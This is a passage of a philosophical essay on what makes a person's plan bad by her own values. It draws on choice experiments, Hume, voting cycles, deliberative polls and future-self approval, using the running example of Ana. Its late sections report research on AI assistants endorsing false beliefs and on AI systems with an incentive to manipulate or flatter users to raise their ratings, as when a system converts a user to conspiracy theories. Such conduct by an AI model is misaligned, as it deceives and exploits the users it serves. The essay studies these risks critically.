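People choose between lotteries A and B, then between C and D. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person picks from a pair, so by Savage's axiom only the first 11 tickets should affect the choice. On those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who picks A should therefore pick C, but many people pick A and D.

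When the economist Maurice Allais put choices like these to Savage in Paris in 1952, Savage's answers broke his own axiom. After thinking about it, Savage changed his choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought there had been no error. Option A guarantees a fortune, and it seemed reasonable to him to pay something for certainty, which neither C nor D offers.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether Savage or Allais was right about ordinary people by giving 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind. Those who had broken the axiom then read Savage's argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Few changed their minds, and breaking the axiom remained the most common response.

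A recent repetition with 147 participants and real money had a similar overall result, but for a different reason. About 41% of participants broke the axiom before reading an argument and about 41% did so afterwards, but many had switched in between. Of those who read Savage's argument, 53% came to obey the axiom, while 36% of those who read Allais's argument adopted the pattern he defended.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, began with principles instead of choices. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates, six rules, including transitivity and independence, two of the conditions for a utility function. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose between lotteries for them or to choose for themselves, and their decisions could affect their pay. On average, about 85% accepted each rule. Only about 10% accepted the opposite versions, so most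 people weren't agreeing to whatever they were offered.

Participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not. The researchers showed them each conflict, with the rule and the offending choices side by side, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. There were 468 such conflicts:

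- In 47%, participants changed their choices to fit the rule.
- In 13%, they dropped the rule and kept their choices.
- In 37%, they left the conflict in place.
- In the remaining 3%, they made some other change, such as new choices that still broke the rule.

Nielsen and Rehbeck count a choice as a mistake if the person gives it up once she understands how it conflicts with a rule she accepts. By this definition, participants identified many of their own mistakes without being told what to want. This is good evidence that actual reflection can correct people by standards they already hold.

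The results are weaker for independence, the condition most closely related to Savage's axiom. In the laboratory, participants changed their choices in 34% of conflicts with independence and made no change in 47%. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a simpler experiment online with 500 people. Those who had accepted independence changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts and dropped it in 24%. Those who had accepted its deliberately unreasonable opposite changed their choices to fit that rule just as often, in 31% of conflicts, and dropped it in 22%.

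The more reflective participants did not side with the independence axiom more often, either. The online experiment tested participants' tendency to check a tempting first answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the axiom about twice as often as they dropped it (36% to 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% to 30%).

People may have left some of the conflicts alone only because they were tired. In a version of the laboratory experiment where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts in place at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last.

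*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts this approach, in which people first endorse a principle in the abstract, with one that confronts them directly. The experiments also differed in who reconsidered. Slovic and Tversky gave people who had obeyed Savage's axiom a reason to break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't let participants revise choices that already fitted a rule, so nobody could change those choices in response to an argument like Allais's. Both designs are fair, but they allowed different kinds of second thoughts. The experiments on choice blindness also found that people who have been led to defend an answer may come to believe it.

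Both kinds of experiment used problems that fit on a page, and the participants had no settled attachment to any particular lottery. If people who reflect on a problem about 100 lottery tickets can reasonably reach opposite conclusions, we have little reason to expect reflection to produce a single answer about how to live.

### Whether Ana could think again

When Ana actually reflects on the plan, she endorses it. She has correct predictions and understands them, and she still approves when she judges the plan calmly. Unlike the unwilling addict, she does not want to be rid of her wish to go.

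A hypothetical Ana might disagree with the real one because the real one has correctly predicted some things without vividly knowing what they are like. Suppose she tries nursing for a fortnight and, after ten broken nights, decides she would rather stay in the city, pay for a carer and visit every month. She hasn't found any prediction to be false, since the adviser had told her how tiring it would be. But she now knows what that tiredness is like, which on Lewis's account makes her better placed to judge.

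It also makes her worse placed to judge, because exhausted people tend to think mostly about sleep. She now knows vividly what the nights are like, but she may have lost sight of what it would mean for her father to spend them with a stranger. If she went back to the city and slept for a week, she might change her mind again.

To decide which verdict counts, the adviser could ask the rested Ana what she thinks of the change. She might say that she hadn't understood how resentful she would become, and that this matters to her. Her experience over the fortnight would then have corrected her earlier judgement, and the plan would be bad by a standard she accepts. If she says she was too tired to think, her earlier judgement stands. In both cases, a verdict counts because of her reasons for accepting it, not because it came later or followed more thought.

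She might also find both verdicts reasonable. She could clearly remember the nights and picture her father, and still favour the village on some days and the city on others. What she would endorse on reflection would then not show that either choice was a mistake. The adviser could reasonably suggest that she wait, but she would have to decide when to stop thinking, and her father's illness limits how long she can take.

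## The judgement of a community

The villagers would praise Ana if she came back, and her colleagues would call it a waste. By the standard of the community, a plan is bad if the people someone lives or works with judge it bad. But "a community's values" can mean at least three things.

The judgement of a community may mean what its members now approve of. If a man wants to paint his house purple and most of his neighbours hate the idea, his plan is bad by this standard, whatever their reasons.

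They may instead mean what is good by the standards of the group's shared practices and concepts. Suppose a member of a chess club plans to win a game by moving a piece while his opponent is out of the room. If the opponent is unpopular, the other members might approve of the plan. It would still be bad by the standards of their shared practice, because it is cheating at chess.

A community's values may also mean what makes the group's life go well. A farmer plans to water a new orchard from the village's only spring, which will run dry in ten years as a result. He knows this and expects to have sold his farm by then. His neighbours look forward to the apples, and no custom limits how much water anyone may take, so the only objection to his plan is the harm it will do to the village.

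### Hume's general point of view

An obvious weakness of counting who approves is that people's approval depends on their own position. A villager who hopes to rent Ana a shop has a reason to like her plan, and a colleague who would have to take over her clients has a reason to dislike it.

David Hume proposed a way to correct for this. He thought moral approval comes from sympathy, our tendency to feel something of what other people feel. Sympathy is stronger towards people who are close to us. An employer may feel more warmly towards a hard-working servant than towards Marcus Brutus in a history book, but he doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man. Hume compared this to eyesight. Objects look smaller as we walk away from them, but we don't conclude that they have shrunk.

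Hume called the corrected view the general point of view. According to Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment*, someone who takes it up sets aside her own interests and responds only through sympathy. She considers the usual effects of a type of character rather than its effects in one case. She also limits her attention to the "narrow circle" of people around the person she is judging, which is mostly the family for a parent but may be a whole country for a statesman.

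From this point of view, Ana's devotion to her father could count as a virtue even if he died the week she arrived. This makes Hume's point of view an awkward test of her plan, because he uses it to judge character, and people with admirable characters sometimes make bad plans.

Many readers, including John Rawls, have taken Hume to be describing an ideal observer who knows everything and has no prejudices. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, rejects this reading. On his account, people would constantly contradict one another if each spoke only from their own position, so they adopt the general point of view as a standard they can all use. Nobody can consult an ideal observer, and people who disagree about how someone's character affects everyone would almost certainly also disagree about what the observer would think of it.

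The narrow circle makes the standard usable but leaves people out. Hume says that when two countries' interests conflict, we judge a statesman by what he does for his own country and ignore the harm to its rivals. Someone who thinks everyone's suffering matters will find this much too narrow. Sayre-McCord expects Hume to answer by asking what reason we have to care about people for whom we feel no sympathy or other concern.

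Hume also says that we must be able to approve of our sense of virtue as well as of virtue itself, a requirement that could expose some bad standards. Suppose the villagers praise daughters who give up their jobs to nurse a parent but expect nothing of sons. If they considered how this habit of praise usually affects the women around them, they might disapprove of it, and their standard would then fail by its own measure. But Sayre-McCord points out that passing this test gives a standard no independent support and shows only that it is free of one serious defect.

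### When a majority has no ranking

A group may also have no consistent ranking of the options, even if every member does. Suppose the village owns an empty building, and three councillors rank what it could become:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | bakery | clinic | pub |
| Emil | clinic | pub | bakery |
| Jan | pub | bakery | clinic |

Rosa and Jan prefer the bakery to the clinic. Rosa and Emil prefer the clinic to the pub. Emil and Jan prefer the pub to the bakery. Each comparison has a majority of two to one, and the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each councillor's are transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century.

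If the councillors vote on two options at a time, the order determines the result. If they start with the bakery against the clinic, the bakery wins and then loses to the pub. If they start with the clinic against the pub, the clinic wins and then loses to the bakery. Whoever sets the order can get any of the three. The councillors could also bargain, but the outcome would show what each of them will accept, not what the village prefers.

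If three people ranked three options at random, about 6% of the possible combinations of rankings (12 of 216) would produce a cycle. Cycles can't occur among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a single line, such as from cheap to expensive, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. So a discussion can remove a cycle by getting people to agree on what the choice is about, even if they still disagree about which option is best.

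When a majority's preferences form a cycle, for each option there is another that a majority prefers. If Ana's bakery is a bad plan because most of the council would rather have a pub, then the pub and the clinic are bad plans for the same reason.

### Words that describe and judge

Shared concepts can support a judgement without a vote. Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "loyal" thick concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls a man cruel is saying, roughly, that he is willing to make others suffer, and is also condemning him for it. "Good" and "wrong" are thin by comparison, because they evaluate something but barely describe it.

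Some philosophers think we can split a thick concept, such as loyalty, into a neutral description and a separate attitude. Others, such as John McDowell, doubt it. A visitor to a village might have a list of everything the villagers had ever called loyal and still be unable to tell whether the word applied to a new case, unless she understood why they cared about loyalty. If McDowell is right, people can use an abstraction like "loyal" properly only if they grasp its point.

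Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ordering, like a utility function, leaves out people's reasons and what an action means to the people around them. When people bow in greeting, the bow shows respect because they share a practice that gives it that meaning. A model built from preferences might explain the bow by adding a private reward for bowing, which misses what it means. If one group ranks free speech above restrictions on harmful speech and another ranks them the other way round, the orderings make this look like a difference in taste, but the groups may have reasons they could debate, such as the search for truth or people's safety.

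A defender of preferences could include an act's meaning in the description of each option, so that "bowing to show respect" and "bowing to stretch" are different outcomes. Edelman and colleagues accept that preference models can technically represent a lot of social behaviour. Their stronger argument is that somebody must already understand the practice to know which outcomes to distinguish. They propose "thick models of value", which would record how values relate to reasons and practices, but they describe this work as still mostly theoretical.

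A concept can apply to a person who doesn't accept the judgement it carries. When a lawyer asked Oscar Wilde in court whether a story was blasphemous, he reportedly said the word was not one of his. He could have known exactly which stories his contemporaries called blasphemous without thinking anything was wrong with them. If Ana felt the same way about "loyal", the villagers could correctly tell her that leaving her father was disloyal by their standard, and she could reasonably ask why that should matter to her.

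### What is good for the group

A group's votes and shared words may not show what makes its life go well. Edelman and colleagues say that political pressure keeps attention on test scores in schools, so parents and voters argue about how to improve them. They may never discuss a shared aim of raising creative or well-rounded citizens. People could then vote consistently and use their concepts correctly while neglecting something that matters to nearly all of them.

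To use this standard, we need to know what counts as a group's good. If it is the total well-being of the members, the village would probably do best if Ana nursed five elderly people instead of one, which might be dreadful for her. If it also includes trust or a shared way of life, we have to weigh these against the members' comfort. In either case, the standard may give Ana a moral reason to change her plan, but it doesn't show that the plan is bad for her or bad by her values.

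### Group judgements after discussion

Groups, like individuals, can reconsider their views. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In 2019, more than 500 registered voters met near Dallas for a long weekend to take part in one such poll, America in One Room. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from nearly 80% to about 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from over 60% to about 20%.

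Shifts this large suggest that an ordinary poll may be a poor guide to what a community would think after discussion. Better information is a reason to think the later opinions were better, but the shifts themselves don't show that. They also don't show that talking changed people's minds, since the voters had been reading and thinking too.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect a group's values, without averaging them, as a target for training AI systems. They asked 500 Americans, chosen to be representative, how a chatbot should respond to three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what they paid attention to when they made similar choices. It set aside considerations that were only a means to something else. For example,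 when someone is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a friend, whether it allows an intimate conversation counts as a value, but whether it is open doesn't. The model then summarised each value on a card.

Participants next judged which of two values was wiser in a given context. The researchers call one value wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. For example, Ana might start with "be there whenever my father calls" and come to prefer "care for him in a way I can keep up for years", which keeps what mattered about the first value and adds something it left out. The researchers link many such judgements into what they call a moral graph. They didn't want to average the values because people's values depend on their circumstances and improve as they learn, so an average would reflect middling wisdom rather than the most advanced.

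About 89% of the participants felt that the process represented them well, and about as many thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had named these people as experts. This is encouraging, but the percentages measure only how people felt. The language model also wrote the cards that people accepted as their own, and the choice-blindness experiments show that people sometimes adopt answers they never gave. In their later work, Edelman and colleagues warn that it can be hard to distinguish what users would have said from a model's suggestion that they accepted. Combining many people's judgements of wisdom could also produce a cycle of majorities, as it did with the councillors.

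Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) looked for statements that a divided group could endorse together. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes their system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, as running a kind of simulated election. Participants wrote down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted perhaps 32 group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combined these rankings to choose a winner. Participants could then criticise the winning statement, and the machine could revise it. The experiments involved over 5,000 people in the UK, according to The Living Library's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

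Participants preferred the machine's statements to human mediators' 56% of the time, and their groups ended up less divided. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* adds that the machine's statements presented the majority's position better but did not differ in how they included the minority's. After incorporating participants' criticisms, the machine tended to give minority views disproportionate weight.

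A statement that everyone can sign may hide what they disagree about. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's 2025 argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues (2025) on choosing several statements, rather than one, to represent a population's opinions proportionally. Using several statements fits the view that a group's values are a collection of abstractions, since one summary may describe the villagers who want a clinic and another those who want a pub.

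Machines can also make it harder for a minority to be heard. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior member who disagreed with them. When an AI posted its own counterarguments, the junior members were more satisfied. When it reworded their private messages and mixed them with its own arguments to hide who had written them, the junior members took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The senior members discounted messages that seemed to come from a machine, so the junior members felt ignored even when the AI had passed on their views.

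More recent work has used AI to prepare people for a discussion instead of summarising it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss policies such as work requirements for Medicaid. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. Discussions after the chatbot were about 0.3 standard deviations better than those after the video, and the gain came mainly from groups whose members disagreed. People who had used the chatbot tended to change their minds before the discussion, and the others during it.

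"Better" here means things like justifying one's claims and respecting counterarguments. The same language model that ran the chatbot also scored the messages, and the researchers checked its ratings against human judgements on a sample. A group could score highly and still reach a terrible conclusion.

### The reformer

Some communities have been terribly wrong. For example, a shopkeeper in a slave-holding town in the American South in the 1840s might plan to hide people escaping slavery. Her neighbours would disapprove, consider it theft by their customs, and believe that the town's prosperity depends on slavery. If the community's judgement makes plans good or bad, her plan seems to be bad, yet most people today would say that she was right and the town was wrong.

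Part of the trouble is that the neighbours have left out the enslaved people, who also live and work in the town. Anyone who counted them could hardly say that slavery made the town's life go well. They are also among the people a slaveholder affects most, so they should be inside Hume's narrow circle. But counting them may not change the result of a vote, because if they are a tenth of the population, the majority can still condemn the shopkeeper.

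A better reply from defenders of shared concepts is that reformers usually appeal to standards their community already holds. In an 1852 speech against slavery, Frederick Douglass appealed to the Declaration of Independence and the Bible, which his audience revered. The shopkeeper could point out that her neighbours would call it cruel to take a free woman's child away, and ask why they don't say the same when a slaveholder sells an enslaved woman's child. On this view, she understands the town's values better than her neighbours do. Edelman and colleagues similarly argue that general moral principles supported the rejection of slavery, while a model containing only preferences would show an arbitrary change in what people wanted.

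This reply explains how a community can be mistaken by its own standards, but it doesn't guarantee that those standards support the reformer. Her neighbours could become consistent by deciding that "cruel" never applied to the treatment of enslaved people, and many slaveholders reasoned roughly this way. Some reformers also need concepts that their community lacks. Before the 1970s, women had no common name for sexual harassment, and many people dismissed it as flirting. If a town had no principle that counted against slavery, few people would conclude that slavery was acceptable there. Moral relativists, who think moral judgements are true only relative to some group's standards, have to explain why that reaction isn't just our own community's verdict on another.

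### Ana's village and her colleagues

Ana belongs to more than one community, and they disagree. Under Hume's method, the relevant circle depends on the role in which we are judging someone, but this doesn't seem to settle which community should judge Ana's move to the village. As a daughter she mostly affects her father, and as an accountant she affects her clients and colleagues, but moving is a single decision that she makes in both roles.

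In *Hume's General Point of View*, Ben-Moshe argues that several spectators must construct the general point of view together, after sympathising with at least some of the people in at least some of the circles of the person they are judging. Ana's spectators might include someone who had heard her father calling at night and someone who had watched her colleagues struggle through the tax season without her. Together they would understand her plan better than the villagers or the accountants do alone. They might agree that the plan would help her father a great deal and inconvenience the firm, but still disagree about whether she was wasting her training.

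Ana has more reason to accept a community's judgement if she already wants something that its practices help to define. If the chess player wants to win at chess, he can't do it by cheating, because the practice of chess determines what counts as winning. Ana wants to look after her father, and she learned what that involves partly from the people who brought her up. Suppose she planned to live next door to him and leave all the nursing to a paid carer. The villagers might tell her that neither they nor she had ever meant that by looking after someone. If she agreed, she would have discovered that the plan was bad by her own values.

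Her colleagues could make a similar appeal if she had always wanted to be a good accountant. "Waste" would then express a concern she shared, and she would have to weigh it against her father's care. If she had only ever wanted the salary, they could still tell her what accountants admire, but she would have no reason yet to think her plan was a mistake.

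## Approval by a future self

The villagers and Ana's colleagues would judge her plan as onlookers, but in five years Ana could judge it from experience. She would be glad she went, so the plan is good by the standard of the future self. People often reason this way, as when someone who doesn't feel like swimming goes because she knows she will be glad afterwards.

A later self may be glad of a choice because he knows more, or because he values different things. Suppose a man dreads a new job but takes it anyway, and a year later he is glad he did. The work may have turned out to be easier than he expected, in which case he would have wanted the job from the start if he had known. Or he may have come to love the status, which he used to find silly. Knowing in advance that this would happen might have put him off.

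Ana would be glad partly because village life had changed her. She might also learn what daily life there feels like, which a correct description doesn't fully convey. But she wouldn't have discovered a mistake about the village, because her predictions are correct.

### When the later self knows less

People looking back rely on memory, which leaves things out. In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues reported an experiment in which 32 men twice put a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, the hand stayed in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but lasted another 30 seconds while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to 15°C, which most of the men found less painful but still unpleasant. When the men had to choose a trial to repeat, 22 chose the long one.

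The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and 30 seconds more. Kahneman and his colleagues concluded that people judge a painful episode mostly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose a man's pain is 8 out of 10 throughout the short trial and falls to 5 for the last 30 seconds of the long one. Readings taken every ten seconds add up to 48 for the short trial and 63 for the long one. But the average of the worst and final moments is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one, so he remembers the long trial as milder.

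The men probably chose extra pain because they had lost track of how much there was. People seem to think a gentle ending to a holiday or a life is worth having for its own sake, and perhaps it is, but that is hard to believe about half a minute of slightly warmer water. Ana could lose track in the same way. If her father's last months were peaceful, she might remember the whole period of nursing as easier than it was.

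A later self can also know less because somebody has misled her. Sharma and colleagues searched conversations with Claude for signs that distortion had happened, as well as for the potential for it. About 1 conversation in 2,100 (0.048%) contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. About 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) contained signs that the user had acted against their own values, such as regret at sending a message that Claude wrote. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

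The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up much less often than average when they seemed to have acted or made value judgements against their own values, but more often than average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers counted expressions of regret as signs that something had gone wrong. The high ratings are more worrying because most users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, at least within the same conversation, so their later verdict wouldn't have revealed the problem.

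Developers train assistants partly with preference models, programs that predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one by generating 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite the kinds of distortion they were studying. Picking the answers that the model scored highest barely changed how common harmful answers were.

### The child who ate too many sweets

In 2023, Steven Byrnes and a commenter on one of his posts argued about a case in which the later self seems to know more. A child thinks eating lots of sweets is wonderful. She eats as many as she likes, feels sick, and no longer wants to.

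Byrnes thinks the child's values changed. Sweets had been rewarding in the past, so the idea of eating lots of them attracted her. When she overate, her brainstem sent a strong negative signal, and her brain's learning process made the idea unattractive. On this account, she hadn't been wrong about what she wanted before she overate.

The commenter thought the child's first desire was ill-considered. People choose by imagining what an option will be like, and she hadn't imagined getting sick, like someone who buys a burrito from a dubious stall thinking only of the taste. The commenter added that children who can eat what they want tend to settle on what suits their bodies, and inferred that the desire for sweets had been serving the child's health all along without her knowing it.

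The commenter accepted Byrnes's description of how the brain learns and didn't think the two accounts excluded each other. The commenter and Byrnes disagreed mainly about whether the child had corrected a mistake or merely changed.

Two tests would help to settle this. If a vivid and accurate description of the sickness would have put her off, her desire depended on an incomplete picture. We could also offer her sweets with a pill that reliably prevented sickness. If she wanted them again, she still likes sweets and has only learned what they do to her. If they still disgusted her, her tastes have changed. Adults' tastes can change this way too. The psychologist Martin Seligman caught stomach flu after eating sauce béarnaise and couldn't stand the sauce afterwards, although he knew it hadn't made him ill.

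But suppose she does want the sweets again when she has the pill. Byrnes could say that she used to value eating lots of sweets and now values eating them without getting sick. The commenter could say that she had always valued eating them without getting sick. She had never had to choose between the two, so her earlier behaviour fits both descriptions.

If values are abstractions, there may be nothing more to discover. "She wants lots of sweets" was a good summary as long as the child never got very many, but it didn't cover the day she overate. Calling the desire ill-considered applies a further standard, that a desire should persist once the person fully understands its results. Ana already predicts the results of her plan correctly and approves of it, so her later gladness can't correct her present view the way the sickness might correct the child's.

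The commenter also uses future approval to decide when a parent should interfere. The commenter lets their daughter eat whatever she wants on Sundays but would stop her from playing in a busy street, and expects her to be glad of both when she grows up.

### Being glad without having had a reason

A prediction that you will later be glad of a decision can be correct and still not be a good reason to make it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. Doctors offer him a cochlear implant that would let him hear and learn to speak. The parents know several deaf adults whose friendships, interests and characters owe a lot to their deafness, and who are glad to be who they are. If the parents refuse the implant, Stevie will probably become a happy deaf adult too. They will love him as he is and won't wish he had become a very different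 person, so they will be glad they refused.

Harman thinks it would be reasonable for them to be glad, but she doesn't think this shows they should refuse. Their reasoning seems to depend on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It says, roughly, that you should prefer something now if you can reasonably expect that you will later have a reasonable preference for it and be no worse placed to judge it.

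A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. If Ana knew that better evidence would convince her tomorrow that a bridge was unsafe, she should believe it today. A belief is supposed to be true, and the truth about the bridge doesn't depend on when she thinks about it. But reasonable preferences can depend on whom we love, and that changes. In twenty years, Stevie's parents would love a particular deaf man. Today they love a baby, and deafness has not yet shaped his character, so they don't have the same reason to prefer that he remain deaf.

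Harman believes that being deaf is considerably worse than being hearing, a view many deaf people reject. But her argument against the principle depends only on the weaker claim that the parents aren't required to prefer refusing the implant.

An obvious objection to the parents' reasoning is that they would also be glad if they had accepted the implant. Harman agrees that this shows something is wrong with the reasoning, but she doesn't think it explains what. Her example of a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby suggests that someone who will be glad either way can still choose wrongly, though people often say otherwise. The girl would love the baby and be glad she had it, but she would also be glad if she waited. Harman thinks it would still be unreasonable to have the baby now, because the girl's life would go so much better if she waited.

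We also can't solve the problem by asking which choice would make someone gladder. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely managing. A fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off, but once it was born, Mary would find it unbearable to think of the child not existing. If she stopped at four, she would be only mildly glad she had been prudent.

Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually good evidence that one should make it, since people are usually glad of a choice because it was the better one. She says this evidence can be defeated if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

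In five years, Ana would probably be glad for several of these reasons. She would be glad that someone had looked after her father. She already loves him, so she can share that attitude today, unlike Stevie's parents, who can't yet love the man he would become. She might also be glad because she could no longer imagine wanting to be an accountant. She would then resemble someone in another of Harman's examples, who likes challenging authority, joins the army reserves and comes to value the respect for authority she learns there. Ana has much less reason to count this second kind of gladness in favour of the plan.

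*A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) defends the view that a person has a reason for an action only if it serves one of her current desires, so a future desire alone gives her no reason. Thomas Nagel had objected that it would be irrational to act on a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow. The paper replies that present desires about the future, correctly understood, can account for prudence. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring*, accepts that future reasons sometimes have authority over what we decide now. Ana could give her later gladness some weight on either view, since she presumably cares today about how her life will go.

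### Preferences that adjust to what is available

After five years, Ana might also be glad because she had no easy way back. She would have sold her flat and given up her job, and people tend to make peace with what they can't change. Jon Elster, a social theorist, called preferences that form this way adaptive. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, he compared them to the preferences of the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox doesn't notice what he is doing, unlike a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less.

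If Ana would have come to approve of any place where she was stuck, her approval would be poor evidence that the village was good for her. Elster proposed that we can often distinguish adaptation from learning by whether the change is reversible. Suppose Ana came to prefer the village and then had to spend a year in the city. If she soon preferred the city again, her preferences had probably adapted to where she lived. If she still preferred the village, she had more likely learned something from living in both places. The test isn't conclusive, because five years of habit might take longer than a year to wear off.

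We may also be tempted to call a preference adaptive just because we disagree with it. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised the view that deaf people who prefer their lives to hearing ones have an adaptive preference. Harman doesn't think they are misguided either. She thinks someone can reasonably prefer having a trait that has shaped who she is, even if it would have been better not to have it.

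### Two selves who each approve

Suppose Ana rates from 0 to 10 how satisfying each life would be by her own tastes. Today she gives staying a slightly higher rating than going, although she approves of going because of her father. In five years, her ratings will depend on which life she has led:

| Who is rating | Staying | Going |
|---|---|---|
| Ana today | 6 | 5 |
| Ana in five years, if she stays | 6 | 4 |
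| Ana in five years, if she goes | 2 | 9 |

Whichever life she chooses, she will prefer it to the alternative. Her future self would therefore approve of either plan, so she can't use that approval to choose between them.

The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied choices like this, which she calls transformative. Some experiences teach people what something is like when they could not have learned it any other way. Some also change what people care about most, as having a first child may. Paul imagines a person who could become a vampire. The person's friends who have become vampires all say that it is wonderful and that they would never go back, but they are judging as vampires. Paul argues that people can't make such choices rationally in the usual way, by imagining how each future would feel and picking the best. She suggests they might instead ask whether they want to discover who they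 would become.

Ana grew up in the village and already finds nursing exhausting, so she knows more about her options than the would-be vampire does. But even perfect predictions wouldn't determine which of the ratings in the table should count.

Krister Bykvist, another philosopher, proposed an answer in 2006. He considers someone who will want to be single if she marries and will want to be married if she stays single. He argues that what a person should do for her own sake doesn't depend on how she would have felt about a life she never led. For Ana, we would then ignore the 2 and the 4 and choose the village, because she would give the village a 9 if she lived there and the city a 6 if she stayed.

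It makes sense to judge a life by how satisfying it is for the person living it. But this comparison would also favour giving Ana the imaginary drug that makes her love village life, unless we had a reason to exclude attitudes formed that way.

Richard Pettigrew (2019) compares a person's past, present and future selves to a group of people who have to decide together. He proposes averaging the values these selves give each outcome, with a weight for each self. If Ana gives equal weight to her present and future selves, going scores (5 + 9)/2 = 7 and staying scores (6 + 6)/2 = 6. Going scores higher as long as her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight.

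Her past selves could change the result. Suppose ten years ago she would have rated staying 8 and going 2. With equal weights for all three selves, going scores about 5.3 and staying about 6.7. Ana might think her past self deserves a say because that self gave up a lot for her career, or that she has already had her turn to decide. Pettigrew allows some freedom in choosing the weights, so two people with Ana's ratings could reasonably reach different decisions.

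These calculations also assume that the different selves use the same scale. Village life might make Ana a more generous judge, so that what she then called a 9 would feel like what she now calls a 5.5. In that case, going would score below 6 no matter how much weight her future self got. Ana couldn't check this directly, before or after going, because she would need both sets of tastes at once.

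### When an adviser can change the ratings

An adviser who is guided by Ana's later ratings may have a reason to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in AI systems. In the usual mathematical model, a system takes actions that change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for a step is R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the state of the world before action a and s′ the state after it. Because an action can change θ as well as s, the same person may score the same step differently at different times.

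In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, he would score being shown one at −100. Once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at 100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one, so the total is higher than for doing nothing from the third step onwards. If the system scores everything by Bob's final preferences, converting him scores higher from the first step, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion.

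Ana's case shows how much depends on the choice of rule. Suppose her tastes change at the end of the first year, and we add up yearly ratings over five years:

| Ratings that count | Staying | Going |
|---|---|---|
| By her tastes today | 30 | 25 |
| By her tastes at the end | 30 | 45 |
| By her tastes at the time | 30 | 41 |
| By the tastes she would have if she stayed | 30 | 21 |

Two of these rules favour going and two favour staying, although the predictions are the same in every row. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including versions of these four, and find serious problems with all eight.

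A system that follows a person's initial preferences can hold her to goals she has outgrown. One example is a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie likes while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

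A system guided by people's final preferences has the most freedom to manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule, because people rate an answer after it may have persuaded or flattered them.

Planning for a shorter period helps only sometimes. If we judge each year by the tastes Ana has that year, staying is better over one year (6 to 5), but going is better over two (14 to 12). A system that plans only one step ahead has less to gain from changing people slowly. But it may show them clickbait, which they click on immediately but which makes them trust its recommendations less later.

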